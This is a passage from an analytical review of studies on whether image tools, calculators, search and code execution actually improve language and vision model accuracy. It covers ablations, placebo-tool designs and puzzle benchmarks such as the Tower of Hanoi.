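Guo and colleagues used 15 benchmarks with about 28,000 questions on photographs, text in images, charts and visual mathematics. DeepEyesV2 called a tool on nearly every question, and Thyme on only 804. There were five conditions:

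- Tools on: the agent runs as released.
- Tools forbidden: the same agent gets a prompt that forbids code and tells it to reason in text.
- Pure-text model: a separate model, trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on DeepEyesV2's pool of questions, has never seen a tool call.
- Format only: the agent's tool call stays in the trajectory, including the code, but an empty placeholder replaces the result.
- Result only: the result stays in the trajectory, but the call is gone.

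For the last two conditions, the researchers edited recorded trajectories and had the agent answer again.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the pure-text model is not a strict control. They had another model rewrite the worked examples without tool calls, and they used only 30,000 of the 82,000 reinforcement learning questions to save computing time. Studies of other agents have closer controls. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* compares the same training with and without access to a zoom tool. When tested without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.6% after training with it and 64.4% after training without it. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), the agent trained with tools banned scored 58.1%, 1.1% lower than a version that could use them in training. Evidently, these models could have made most of their gains without using tools in training.

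### Which problems do the tools add?

Turning the tools off changed most total scores only slightly. Among the larger changes, some scores rose and others fell. On ChartQA, DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1 with tools and 83.3 without. On OCRBench, a text-reading test with a maximum score of 1,000, it scored 814 with tools and 866 without.

Guo and colleagues therefore compared solved sets. Let T be the set of problems an agent solves with tools on, F the set it solves with tools forbidden, and P the set the pure-text model solves. The share of T that was also solved without tools is

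|T ∩ (F ∪ P)| / |T|.

Of the 17,335 problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools on, 93.2% were also in at least one of the other two sets, and about 1,170 were in neither. For Thyme, the overlap was 96.0%.

The formula counts two attempts at each problem without tools, each by a different model. With tools forbidden, DeepEyesV2 alone solved only 85% of the problems it had solved with tools. The average also combines very different benchmark results. Of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, the share that neither non-tool setting solved was 0.7% on OCRBench but 25.7% on MathVision, a hard mathematics benchmark.

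Thyme's remaining 4.0% is about 680 problems, and tools can explain hardly any of them. Thyme called a tool on 804 questions, and only 36 of these were ones it solved with tools allowed but failed with tools forbidden. So it solved at least 640 of the 680 "tool-only" problems without calling a tool, and chance or the change of prompt must explain these.

The prompt probably affects scores a great deal. On MathVerse, another mathematics benchmark, Thyme scored 47.3 with tools on and 41.6 with tools forbidden. The gap is more than 220 questions, but Thyme had called a tool on only 48, so a ban can lower a score even when the model would hardly have used the tool. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* reports a similar effect: two models scored 5.8 and 13.0 points lower when the prompt described a zoom tool they couldn't use than when it didn't mention the tool. Experiments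 on text tasks separate this prompt effect from the tool's own effect more fully.

### Four outcomes of a tool call

For each question on which an agent called a tool, Guo and colleagues compared its answer with the one it gave when tools were forbidden. If both were right, the call preserved a success, and if both were wrong, it left a failure unrepaired. If only the answer with tools was right, they counted an error corrected. If only the answer without tools was right, they counted an error induced. DeepEyesV2's results, in percent, were:

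| | Right with tools forbidden | Wrong with tools forbidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right with tools on** | 52.3 (success preserved) | 9.3 (error corrected) | 61.6 |
| **Wrong with tools on** | 9.4 (error induced) | 29.0 (failure unrepaired) | 38.4 |
| **Total** | 61.7 | 38.3 | 100 |

Corrections and induced errors cancel almost exactly, at about 2,600 questions each. Two identical runs of an unstable agent would produce the same pattern, so these counts do not establish that the tool caused the changes, despite the names. Guo and colleagues repeated their evaluations and found that scores moved by at most 1.3 points, but they do not report how many individual answers changed, which a repeat-run control needs.

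Running with tools corrected about 220 of DeepEyesV2's answers on ChartQA and induced 95 errors, while on OCRBench it corrected 13 and induced 65. On a paired test, either split would arise by chance less than once in a million times. Tools therefore helped on ChartQA and hurt on OCRBench, and the overall balance hides both effects.

Thyme's results give a rough estimate of how many answers could change by chance. It called a tool on only 123 of about 15,200 mathematics questions, so blanking the calls or the results could directly affect less than 1% of its answers. Yet 10.4% of its mathematics answers changed between right and wrong in the result-only condition, and 11.2% in the format-only condition. Most of these changes probably come from variation between runs, either in Thyme or in the model judge that marked some of the answers. When Guo and colleagues forbade tools, 23.2% of DeepEyesV2's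 mathematics answers changed. If DeepEyesV2 is as unstable as Thyme, nearly half of those changes would have happened anyway.

Forbidding tools also changed how much DeepEyesV2 wrote. On MathVision, its output rose from 904 to 1,626 tokens (word fragments) per question, so longer written reasoning may have made up for the missing tools. On V* Bench, which asks about small details in photographs, its output fell from 354 tokens to 56.

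The few cases in which Thyme called a tool for mathematics look better, with 27 corrections and only 4 induced errors. If corrections and errors were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about once in 30,000 times. The harmful prompt may account for some of the corrections, but the result suggests that a tool can help an agent that uses it selectively.

### Does a useful-looking call matter?

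For a process-level evaluation, the researchers used Qwen3-VL-30B to judge every trajectory that contained a tool call. The judge labelled the call a genuine contribution only if its output was new and correct and the agent used it correctly. People checked a random 40% of the trajectories and broadly agreed with the judge.

On photographs, 63.7% of DeepEyesV2's tool calls failed or contributed nothing. On mathematics, 47.7% only confirmed what the agent had already worked out, and the judge labeled 40.4% as genuine contributions. However, with tools forbidden, DeepEyesV2 still solved 59.7% of the problems with a call labeled this way, close to the 61.7% it solved among all problems on which it had called a tool. The label therefore shows that the tool's output played a part in the written solution, but provides little evidence about whether the agent needed it.

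*CodeV* (2025) uses a simpler process measure, the share of correct answers for which at least one crop shows the object the question asks about. An agent that answers correctly but merely displays the whole photograph would still pass if the judge could see the object in it. The measure also doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly before it cropped the right spot.

### Keeping only the call or only the result

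The two conditions with edited trajectories test which part of a tool call the agent's answer depends on. Guo and colleagues measured agreement with the tools-on condition as the share of questions that the agent answered correctly in both conditions or incorrectly in both. All figures are percentages.

| | DeepEyesV2: tools forbidden | Result only | Format only | Thyme: tools forbidden | Result only | Format only |
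|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 82.9 | 82.8 | 90.0 | 92.4 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Text in images | 90.7 | 92.8 | 93.9 | 95.9 | 99.0 | 96.5 |
| Charts | 83.3 | 85.8 | 90.8 | 93.0 | 96.3 | 95.9 |
| Mathematics | 76.8 | 77.7 | 82.9 | 84.8 | 89.6 | 88.8 |

DeepEyesV2's answers vary with the format of the tool call, but once it has written the code, it usually gives the same answer whether or not it receives the output. The code may guide the answer, for example by specifying which region to examine or by setting out a calculation that the model can finish without running the code. The model may also have determined the answer before writing the code.

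The result-only condition has its own problem, because tool results without calls are unlike anything in the agent's training. On MathVerse, DeepEyesV2 scored 52.2 with tools on, 48.6 with tools forbidden and 40.2 with results only. Since the result-only score was lower than the score without tools, the edit itself must have lowered it. The format-only score was 48.0, about the same as with tools forbidden, so the returned results probably help on this benchmark.

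Thyme tracks the returned result, which would mean that it uses that information. But the evidence for a difference between its two conditions comes almost entirely from questions about reading text in images, where agreement differs by 2.5 points, or about 80 questions. The difference is about four questions on photographs and about 30 on charts. Thyme called a tool on only 16 chart questions, so some of the chart difference must have another cause.

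An agent trained with the images its tools return may also perform badly when those images are removed. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* by removing the images during training as well. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on DeepEyesV2's 65,000 worked examples, once with the returned images and once with a short text placeholder instead of each image. The model trained and tested with placeholders averaged 71.2 across six benchmarks, and the one trained and tested with images averaged 69.8.

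Shao and colleagues conclude that the gain from tool training comes from the text of the call. Their results support the narrower claim that the model did not need the returned images. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answering directly without tools or extra training, averaged 73.9 on the same six benchmarks. Both trained versions improved only on the original model's poor performance when it had to work as an agent, so the comparison does not show that writing a tool call is better than answering directly.

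### Agents that depend on the returned image

Models differ in how much they depend on what an image tool returns. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six models, replacing every crop a model asked for with a random crop of the same image. On V* Bench, Thyme's accuracy fell only from 83.2% to 82.2%, while Mini-o3's fell from 87.8% to 23.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 91.1% to 30.4%.

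These drops greatly overstate what the tool adds. Without any tool, Mini-o3 scored 82.3% and Qwen3-VL-8B 84.2%, so the working tool raised their scores by only 5.5 and 6.9 points. With random crops, the models often detected that the image did not match their request and called the tool again until they reached the call limit. When Wang and colleagues made the models answer at that point, accuracy recovered somewhat but remained well below normal. Only removing the tool measures how many successes need it, because random crops also mislead the agent.

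The tool helped more on harder visual searches. On VisualProbe, Mini-o3 scored 33.7% without it and 55.0% with it, a much larger gain than any Guo and colleagues found for their two agents.

Even Thyme gained from its tools in this study, by 2.6 to 6.3 points depending on the benchmark. On HRBench-4K, a test with high-resolution photographs, Wang and colleagues measured 74.7% without tools and 78.3% with them, whereas Guo and colleagues measured 78.5% without and 77.0% with. The two groups' scores differ by only 1.3 points with tools but by 3.8 points without them, so whether the tools appear to help may depend on the prompt used for the no-tools test.

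Wang and colleagues also looked for the runs that produced the gains. They recorded the probability a model gave to each answer option after a real crop and after a random one. They called a run calibrated if the model was unsure before its first call, at least one real crop moved it towards the correct option more than a random crop did, and it stopped calling tools in time. For Qwen3-VL-8B on V* Bench, calibrated runs were 20.9% of the total but contributed 7.6 points, more than the net gain of 6.9 points across all runs. This concentration is partly due to the definition, which selects runs where a crop favoured the correct option. The result still shows that most of this model's tool calls added little to its score.

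### Search tools and a larger model

Cropping an image adds no new information, but a web search can supply facts the model does not know. In *ReVision*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, three tools: web search, a page reader and Python. They tested it with and without them on 11,572 questions about images, most of which require specialist knowledge. Accuracy is the average of three runs, and the last column gives the share of all questions that the model answered correctly without tools but incorrectly with them.

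| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy without tools (%) | Accuracy with tools (%) | Right to wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSVQA | 1,378 | 64.9 | 66.6 | 11.2 |
| EXAMS-V | 3,565 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 13.3 |
| MSEarth-MCQ | 2,785 | 65.5 | 68.4 | 7.5 |
| VisualSimpleQA | 500 | 55.2 | 65.6 | 9.0 |
| WikiVQABench | 344 | 74.4 | 76.0 | 6.4 |
| WorldVQA | 3,000 | 36.27 | 36.32 | 7.3 |
| All questions | 11,572 | 57.8 | 60.1 | 9.7 |

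Accuracy rose on all six benchmarks, but the 0.05-point rise on WorldVQA is negligible and the 3-point rise on EXAMS-V is smaller than the spread between runs. The clearest gain was 10.4 points on VisualSimpleQA, which asks for facts about what an image shows. A model can legitimately answer such questions by looking up facts, so the gain does not show that it reasons better about images.

Overall accuracy rose by 2.3 points while 9.7% of answers went from right to wrong, so roughly 12% must have gone from wrong to right. The tools' effect on individual questions therefore looks much larger than their net effect. Pan and colleagues do not report how many answers change between two runs with the same tools, so an unknown share of the changes in each direction is due to chance.

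Searching can mislead a model, as it did on one question about a map. To answer it, the model had to work out what the longwall method of mining applied to. Without tools, it linked the method to a large region labelled "Ironstone mined" and chose the right answer. With tools, it made five searches, reasoned that fireclay occurs with coal and that miners often extract coal by the longwall method, and chose a wrong answer.

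When the model had tools, it also wrote 60.5% to 89.8% less reasoning in each turn (the text between tool calls). Total reasoning per question fell by 31.3% to 65.2% on five benchmarks but rose by 8.6% on WikiVQABench, where the shorter turns added up to more. The model may have relied on the search results instead of studying the image, or it may have needed less reasoning once it had found a fact. Pan and colleagues do not claim that shorter reasoning caused the wrong answers.

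ReVision is an additional action, meant to recover lost answers, that the model can choose at any point. It starts a separate call to the same model, without tools, to re-examine the image together with the evidence found so far. With ReVision, accuracy was 1.28 to 7.51 points higher than with the ordinary tools across all six benchmarks, and the total amount of reasoning was about the same.

In an ablation that resembles the format-only condition, Pan and colleagues kept the instructions and the action but returned a placeholder instead of a fresh look at the image. On VisualSimpleQA, this empty action produced 5.45 points of the 7.51-point gain, so most of the gain came from the instructions and the notes the model writes when it calls the action. On WorldVQA it produced only 1.41 of 4.58 points, and on WikiVQABench accuracy fell slightly, so most of the gain on those two benchmarks came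 from the second look at the image.

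## Separating the cost of calling a tool from the benefit of running it

The empty action in the *ReVision* ablation worked as a placebo: the model followed the procedure for using a tool but got nothing new from it. A placebo shows how much of a tool's effect comes from the procedure alone. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) uses one on text problems and reports that the procedure can cost a model more correct answers than the tool gains. The researchers call this cost the tool-use tax. (*The Tool Illusion* (2026) uses the word "tax" differently, for the extra text and steps that tools can require of web agents.)

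### What a plain comparison hides

Most studies of tools compare a model's accuracy with and without them. *PRIOR* (2026), for example, removes the tool descriptions, keeps the questions, settings and scoring the same, and subtracts one accuracy from the other. The difference can vary widely even for one model. In *TIDE-Bench* (2026), the model Tool-Star gained 22.6 points from tools on one dataset and lost 3.8 on another.

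Adding a tool changes several things at once. The prompt now describes the tool, the model has to write requests in a fixed format, and the tool returns a result. If performance is about the same with and without the tool, these changes may have had no effect, or a large benefit may have cancelled out a large harm.

The tool-use tax study separates these effects with what it calls a Factorized Intervention Framework. The main comparison has four conditions:

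- Plain reasoning: the model writes a chain of thought and has no tool.
- Tool-style prompt: the prompt has the format used for tool calls, but there is no tool.
- Dummy tool: the model calls a tool that does no useful work.
- Working tool: the model calls the same tool and gets real results.

If A is the accuracy in each condition, the total effect of the tool is

A(working) − A(plain) = [A(style) − A(plain)] + [A(dummy) − A(style)] + [A(working) − A(dummy)].

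The three brackets measure the effect of the prompt's format, the overhead of the calling protocol, and the gain from executing the tool. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 85.44% with plain reasoning on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. It scored 84.84% with the tool-style prompt, 30.64% with a dummy calculator and 52.08% with a working one. Its total effect is therefore

−0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44 = −33.36 points.

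The researchers also tested two other models and a second problem set, HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. All figures below are percentages or percentage points.

| Problems | Model | Plain reasoning | Working tool | Format | Protocol | Execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 85.4 | 52.1 | −0.6 | −54.2 | +21.4 | −33.4 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-32B | 91.4 | 75.8 | −12.8 | −27.6 | +24.8 | −15.6 |
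| GSM8K | GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7 | 76.6 | −4.0 | −37.9 | +27.8 | −14.1 |
| HotPotQA | Qwen3-4B | 74.8 | 72.3 | −3.9 | −14.2 | +15.6 | −2.5 |
| HotPotQA | Qwen3-32B | 84.2 | 83.0 | −0.2 | −1.9 | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| HotPotQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 87.1 | 86.4 | −1.4 | −0.8 | +1.6 | −0.6 |

On HotPotQA, comparing Qwen3-4B's scores with and without tools would show a drop of only 2.5 points. Adding the dummy tool to the comparison separates this drop into a 15.6-point gain from execution and a slightly larger combined loss from format and protocol. For GPT-4.1-mini, the total change of −0.6 points and all its components are small.

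### Distractors are not the main cause

These averages cover five versions of each problem, the original and four with added sentences that the researchers call semantic distractors. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total, which is 72 in all five versions. The distractors are general background about sales, reworded copies of the facts, similar events involving other people, and vague claims, such as one that the combined sales were "possibly noteworthy".

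On GSM8K, the calculator lowered scores more on the original problems than on the versions with distractors, although the researchers present the tax as something that appears when problems contain such noise. With the calculator, Qwen3-4B scored 39.8 points lower on the original problems and about 32 points lower on the versions with distractors. For GPT-4.1-mini, the losses were 17.8 and 13.2 points. The gap narrowed because distractors lowered the scores for plain reasoning but hardly affected the scores with the calculator.

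The HotPotQA results slightly support the researchers' account. Qwen3-32B scored 0.8 points higher with the tool on the original questions and 1.6 points lower on the versions with distractors. But there were only 357 original questions, so the 0.8-point advantage is a difference of three answers.

### Why a working calculator did not help

The researchers' explanation is that the models could already do the arithmetic. Qwen3-4B solved 673 GSM8K problems with the working calculator but not with the dummy. Plain reasoning also solved 603 of them (89.6%), leaving 70 that seemed to need the tool. The overlap was 94.0% for Qwen3-32B and 95.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. A high overlap is unsurprising because plain reasoning solved 85% to 91% of all the problems, but it does mean that the calculator had little to add.

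The result is very different when a model cannot do the work itself. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), twelve models scored 17% to 42% on long permutation problems using chain of thought, and 76% to 94% when they could delegate to an exact solver. The solver made no mistakes, so the remaining failures came from how the models used it, such as badly formatted requests and copying errors. Calling the solver still introduced errors, but the benefit of running it was far larger.

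The difference between the prompts may explain why accuracy fell so far on GSM8K, which the tool's lack of benefit cannot explain alone. The plain-reasoning prompt instructs the model to think step by step before writing anything else. The calculator prompt instructs it to use the tool for all arithmetic, not to compute in its head, and to give the final answer before the explanation. The working-tool condition therefore adds a calculator but also discourages the written reasoning that the models had been using to solve these problems. The most common failure with the calculator was stopping before the calculation was complete, which accounted for 58% of Qwen3-4B's errors and 70% of Qwen3-32B's.

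The researchers also tried a calculator that returned the correct final answer whatever the model sent it. GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.2% with this calculator, still below the 90.7% it scored without any tool. It failed to report the right answer in 17.8% of cases, even though the tool had supplied it.

A useful extra condition would keep the step-by-step prompt and make the calculator optional. Without that condition, the experiment shows that this way of using a calculator harms these models, but it doesn't show that calling tools is harmful in general.

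### What makes a good placebo

The prompt also affects what the dummy tool measures. A model that follows the instruction not to calculate in its head, and then gets no result from the calculator, cannot finish without breaking the instruction. Much of the 54.2-point protocol cost for Qwen3-4B may come from this conflict, and would disappear if the model were told that the tool was broken. The 21.4-point gain from execution has the same problem, because it compares a working calculator with a broken one that the model has been told to rely on. Random crops similarly misled image agents.

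A better placebo would leave the model free to solve the problem by other means. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) did this by offering tools that were related to a question but could not answer it. For instance, they asked a model which planet is closest to the Sun and gave it a tool for looking up astronomical data. They put 500 such questions to six models without telling them whether to use the tool.

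The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without a tool and 63.5% with an irrelevant tool available. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of runs. It could identify an anemometer without a tool, but when it had a weather lookup tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope to the instructions raised its score to 64.4%. This loss comes from the tool's presence in the prompt, before any protocol or execution, so a study that always requires a call would not isolate it.

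The effect varies greatly between models. GPT-OSS-20B lost only 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly with the tool available. Newer models seem less affected. In *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of product tasks for agents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Seed-2.1-Pro performed almost identically with and without access to code execution on tasks where they chose not to use it. However, the models' own choices determined which tasks were compared, so these may be tasks where the option was easy to ignore.

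A placebo can also improve results. Anthropic gave Claude a "think" tool that only records a thought the model writes. Willison points out in *The "think" tool* that it "does nothing at all". Yet The Decoder reports that Claude performed 54% better than the baseline on simulated airline customer service when it had this tool and an optimised prompt. Some of the gain may come from the prompt, but writing a request can evidently give a model a useful chance to reason. The protocol term in the equation therefore does not always represent a loss.

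Another design controls for both the amount of added text and its content. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) examines notes in which a model predicts the effect of each possible action. One placebo replaces the notes with neutral text of the same length. Another swaps the notes between actions, so each action gets a plausible prediction meant for a different one. If swapped notes helped as much as the correct ones, the benefit could not come from the content of the predictions.

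### What the G-STEP gate recovers

The tool-use tax study also tests G-STEP, a remedy for answers that the model submits too early. Whenever the model tries to finish, a small classifier uses 120 numerical features of the run so far to estimate whether it should continue. If the estimated probability is at least 5%, the harness prompts the model to recheck its evidence and call the tool again, for up to three extra turns. The researchers trained the classifier mainly on cases where the tool-using run was wrong and plain reasoning was right. A variant called CRITIC also prompts the model to reason in words before the next call.

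On 250 GSM8K problems held out from training, the gate raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.6% to 69.1%, and the variant raised it to 74.9%. Plain reasoning scored 82.6%, so the variant recovered about three-quarters of the loss. The better of the two versions recovered 23% of the loss for Qwen3-32B and 5% for GPT-4.1-mini. On HotPotQA, where the losses were small, no model gained more than 1.8 points.

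Part of the improvement may come from the extra turns the gate gives the model and, in the variant, the extra written reasoning. With such a low threshold, the gate may also intervene in most runs. Comparing it with a version that always asks for another check would show how much the classifier contributes. In all six comparisons, plain reasoning without a tool scored higher than either version of the gate.

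### Adding up the parts

The three parts of the tool-use tax always add up to the total because the intermediate scores cancel, so the sum does not show that the parts are independent. Each part depends on what the researchers had already changed. For instance, if the prompt encouraged written reasoning, a dummy calculator might lower scores only slightly, and a working one would then have little loss to reverse. Both the protocol cost and the execution gain would shrink, even if the total stayed the same.

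*BeyondBench* shows how much such interactions can matter. It tests nine models in five configurations: no tools, a calculator, a Python interpreter, web search, and all three together. It generates its problems, so their answers are not available online. The Easy level covers arithmetic, sorting and counting, the Medium level covers number sequences, and the Hard level covers puzzles such as Sudoku. The table gives accuracy without tools in percent, followed by the gains from tools in percentage points. The last column is the sum of the three single-tool gains.

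| Model and level | No tools | Calculator | Code | Web search | All tools | Sum of single gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Easy | 88.4 | +3.7 | +7.4 | +0.2 | +8.9 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5, Medium | 61.6 | +6.6 | +14.8 | +0.3 | +20.0 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5, Hard | 50.3 | +8.1 | +16.9 | +0.5 | +21.5 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5-nano, Easy | 58.3 | +4.1 | +13.5 | +0.3 | +37.9 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5-nano, Medium | 33.6 | +4.6 | +19.1 | +0.3 | +46.4 | 24.0 |
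| GPT-5-nano, Hard | 22.3 | +8.9 | +26.4 | +0.5 | +47.6 | 35.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Easy | 93.5 | +0.6 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +2.9 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Medium | 75.1 | +1.2 | +4.4 | +0.2 | +6.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Hard | 59.6 | +2.2 | +7.6 | +0.2 | +11.8 | 9.9 |

Code helped most at every level, and it helped more on harder problems. The calculator was slightly better than code on a few tasks that are mostly arithmetic. In division, for example, the calculator raised GPT-5's accuracy from 78.6% to 96.8%, while code raised it to 95.2%. Web search made almost no difference, as expected when there are no answers to find, but it raised GPT-5's score on the published AIME 2025 competition problems from 68.4% to 85.7%.

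It is uncertain how much code helps GPT-5 at the Hard level. Its results on the ten individual tasks average 37.6% without tools and 67.6% with code, a gain of 30 points. The summary figures for the same level are 50.3% and 67.2%, a gain of 17 points. Giving more weight to tasks with more variations does not remove the discrepancy.

For GPT-5, the single-tool gains add up to more than the gain from all tools together, probably because a Python interpreter can do everything a calculator can. On the Hard level, adding the calculator and web search to code raised GPT-5's score by only 4.6 points, although their separate gains add up to 8.7. A tool's measured contribution therefore depends on which tools the model already has. Researchers could average each tool's contribution over every order of adding the tools (its Shapley value), but they would need results for all eight combinations of the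 three tools, and *BeyondBench* has five.

GPT-5-nano shows the opposite pattern. On the Hard level, adding the calculator and web search to code brought another 21.2 points, although their separate gains add up to only 9.3. It is hard to see how a calculator could add so much to an interpreter. The model may also have reasoned for longer in the all-tools runs, and much of the apparent benefit of tools could come from that. In a separate test on Easy problems, its accuracy rose from 52% with minimal reasoning to 96% with a high reasoning budget, similar to its rise from 58% without tools to 96% with all of them.

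*BeyondBench* has no dummy tool, so each gain reflects both the benefit of running the tool and whatever the model loses in handling it. The losses are probably large for small models. GPT-5 interpreted tool results correctly 88.7% of the time, compared with only 32.1% for Qwen2.5-3B. A small gain for a model like Qwen2.5-3B could therefore mean that running the tool helps little, or that the model cannot use the tool's output.

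## Code execution on puzzles and long algorithmic tasks

A calculator adds little when a model can already do the arithmetic, so the best evidence that tools extend what a model can solve comes from tasks with hundreds or thousands of exact steps, where one mistake makes the answer wrong. A public dispute about such tasks began in June 2025, after researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, fail completely on larger versions of simple puzzles.

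### Larger puzzles, longer answers

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which n discs of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Before the largest disc can move, the other n − 1 discs have to move out of the way, and afterwards they have to move back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

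M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Five discs take 31 moves, 8 take 255, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767.

OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to list every move without tools, and a simulator checked the list. They became less accurate as the puzzles grew, and beyond a certain size they got almost nothing right. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight discs. Near that size the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for much more. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help, which suggests that they had difficulty carrying out the steps as well as finding them.

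Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, objected that the Tower of Hanoi test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so the full list for n discs takes about 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens. Twelve discs would take about 40,950 tokens and 13 would take about 81,910, which exceeds the 64,000 that Claude and DeepSeek could write. Fifteen discs would take about 327,670.

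This limit cannot explain failures at 8 discs, where the list takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and argues that models choose to cut long answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues report that with 8 discs the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. Stopping early does not explain such errors, because it would leave a correct but unfinished list.

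A small, steady error rate could produce much of the collapse in accuracy on longer puzzles, without any change in how the model works. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time completes 31 moves without a mistake in 73% of attempts, 255 moves in 8%, and 1,023 moves in about 0.003%.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs. The models wrote it with "very high accuracy", though there were too few trials for a reliable figure. They could evidently state the procedure, but they may have recalled the program from training, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise.

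Lawsen found a clear mistake in another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original study marked models wrong for failing to solve it. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those cases, but they point out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

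### The same puzzles with tools

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, gave tools to DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3 and to their reasoning versions, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They tested each model on the four puzzles in four conditions:

- No tool: the model lists the moves directly.
- Code traced: the model writes code and then works out by itself what the code would print.
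- Code run: the model writes a program and a Python interpreter runs it.
- Scratchpad: the model can write its answer in up to five parts and pass notes from one part to the next.

Each model attempted every puzzle five times at each of six sizes, from 3 to 13. Each table cell shows the total number of successes across all four models, out of 120 attempts.

| Puzzle | No tool | Code traced | Code run | Scratchpad |
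|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 39 | 39 | 120 | 38 |
| Blocks World | 31 | 45 | 78 | 47 |
| River Crossing | 1 | 0 | 24 | 1 |
| Checker Jumping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the Tower of Hanoi, the whole gain came from running the code. Writing code without running it gave the same total as using no tool, and adding a scratchpad for extra room gave nearly the same total. The scratchpad result is evidence against the idea that answer length was the main obstacle, at least for these models.

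In Blocks World, where the player rearranges stacks of blocks, the results depended more on the model. When Python ran their code, both reasoning models succeeded in all 30 attempts, while DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 6 and Qwen 3 in 12. All four had the same interpreter, so the reasoning models must have written better programs.

The 120 attempts are weaker evidence than 120 independent trials would be. With Python, each model had the same number of successes at every size of a given puzzle, as if each program worked either for all sizes or for none. The 30 attempts may therefore amount to five independent programs.

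The River Crossing result has a more serious problem. DeepSeek-R1 produced all 24 successes, 16 of them on puzzles with 7 to 13 pairs. Song and colleagues say they kept the original boat sizes, but the larger puzzles have no solution with those boats. Either the boat was larger than they say or their checker accepted wrong answers.

Tools did not help at all in Checker Jumping, where red and blue pieces swap sides along a row. The researchers conclude that some hard reasoning problems remain out of reach. Yet with three pieces of each colour, the row has only 140 possible arrangements, and a simple program can search them all. The prompt told models to write code without reasoning first, so the uniform scores of zero may reflect the set-up more than the puzzle.

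### Problems that no partial cue can solve

With famous puzzles, nobody can easily rule out that a model recalled the program. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, generated random problems instead, and designed them so that a model needs all the evidence at every step. (OOD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.)

Each problem has a hidden rule that labels a row of zeros and ones as 0 or 1. The rule has many terms, each with a switch and three of 12 numbered positions. A term fires if its switch is on and all three of its positions hold a 1. The label is 1 if an odd number of terms fire, and 0 otherwise.

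The model receives the first g terms and 32 new labelled rows, and must name the three positions of the next term. In these rows, the next term's switch is always on, all later switches are off, and earlier switches are on or off at random.

Suppose two of the three terms are known, with positions {1, 2, 3} and {2, 5, 7}. In one row both switches are on, and every position holds a 1 except 7 and 11, which hold a 0. The first term fires, but the second does not because it includes position 7. If the label is 0, an even number of terms fired, so the third term must have fired too, and its positions cannot include 7 or 11. Other rows rule out more positions until three remain.

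A model that looks only at the earlier terms learns nothing, because the researchers draw each term independently at random. It can only guess among 220 sets of three positions, and is right 0.45% of the time. A model that looks only at the new rows does little better, because the earlier terms scramble the labels. If m earlier switches are on in a row, the chance that its label matches the next term's value differs from one half by

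½ × (1/11)ᵐ.

The advantage is 4.5 percentage points with one active switch and 0.4 with two. This formula covers only single rows, but 32 rows that share the same hidden terms might reveal more together. Koplow and colleagues therefore simulated ideal solvers that had only part of the information. With 31 or more known terms, none of these solvers could do the task.

A larger g gives a solver with all the information more to calculate, but the solver needs no more rows. If a model's accuracy falls as g increases, missing information can't be the reason.

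### What running the code changed

Koplow and colleagues tested Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort, with and without a code interpreter.

| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no tool | Sol 5.6, code | Opus 4.8, no tool | Opus 4.8, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| 127 | 3/100 | 50/50 | 3/100 | 49/50 |
| 255 | 1/100 | 44/46 | 0/100 | 49/50 |

(Four further requests to Sol 5.6 ended in server errors. If they count as failures, its last score with code is 88%.)

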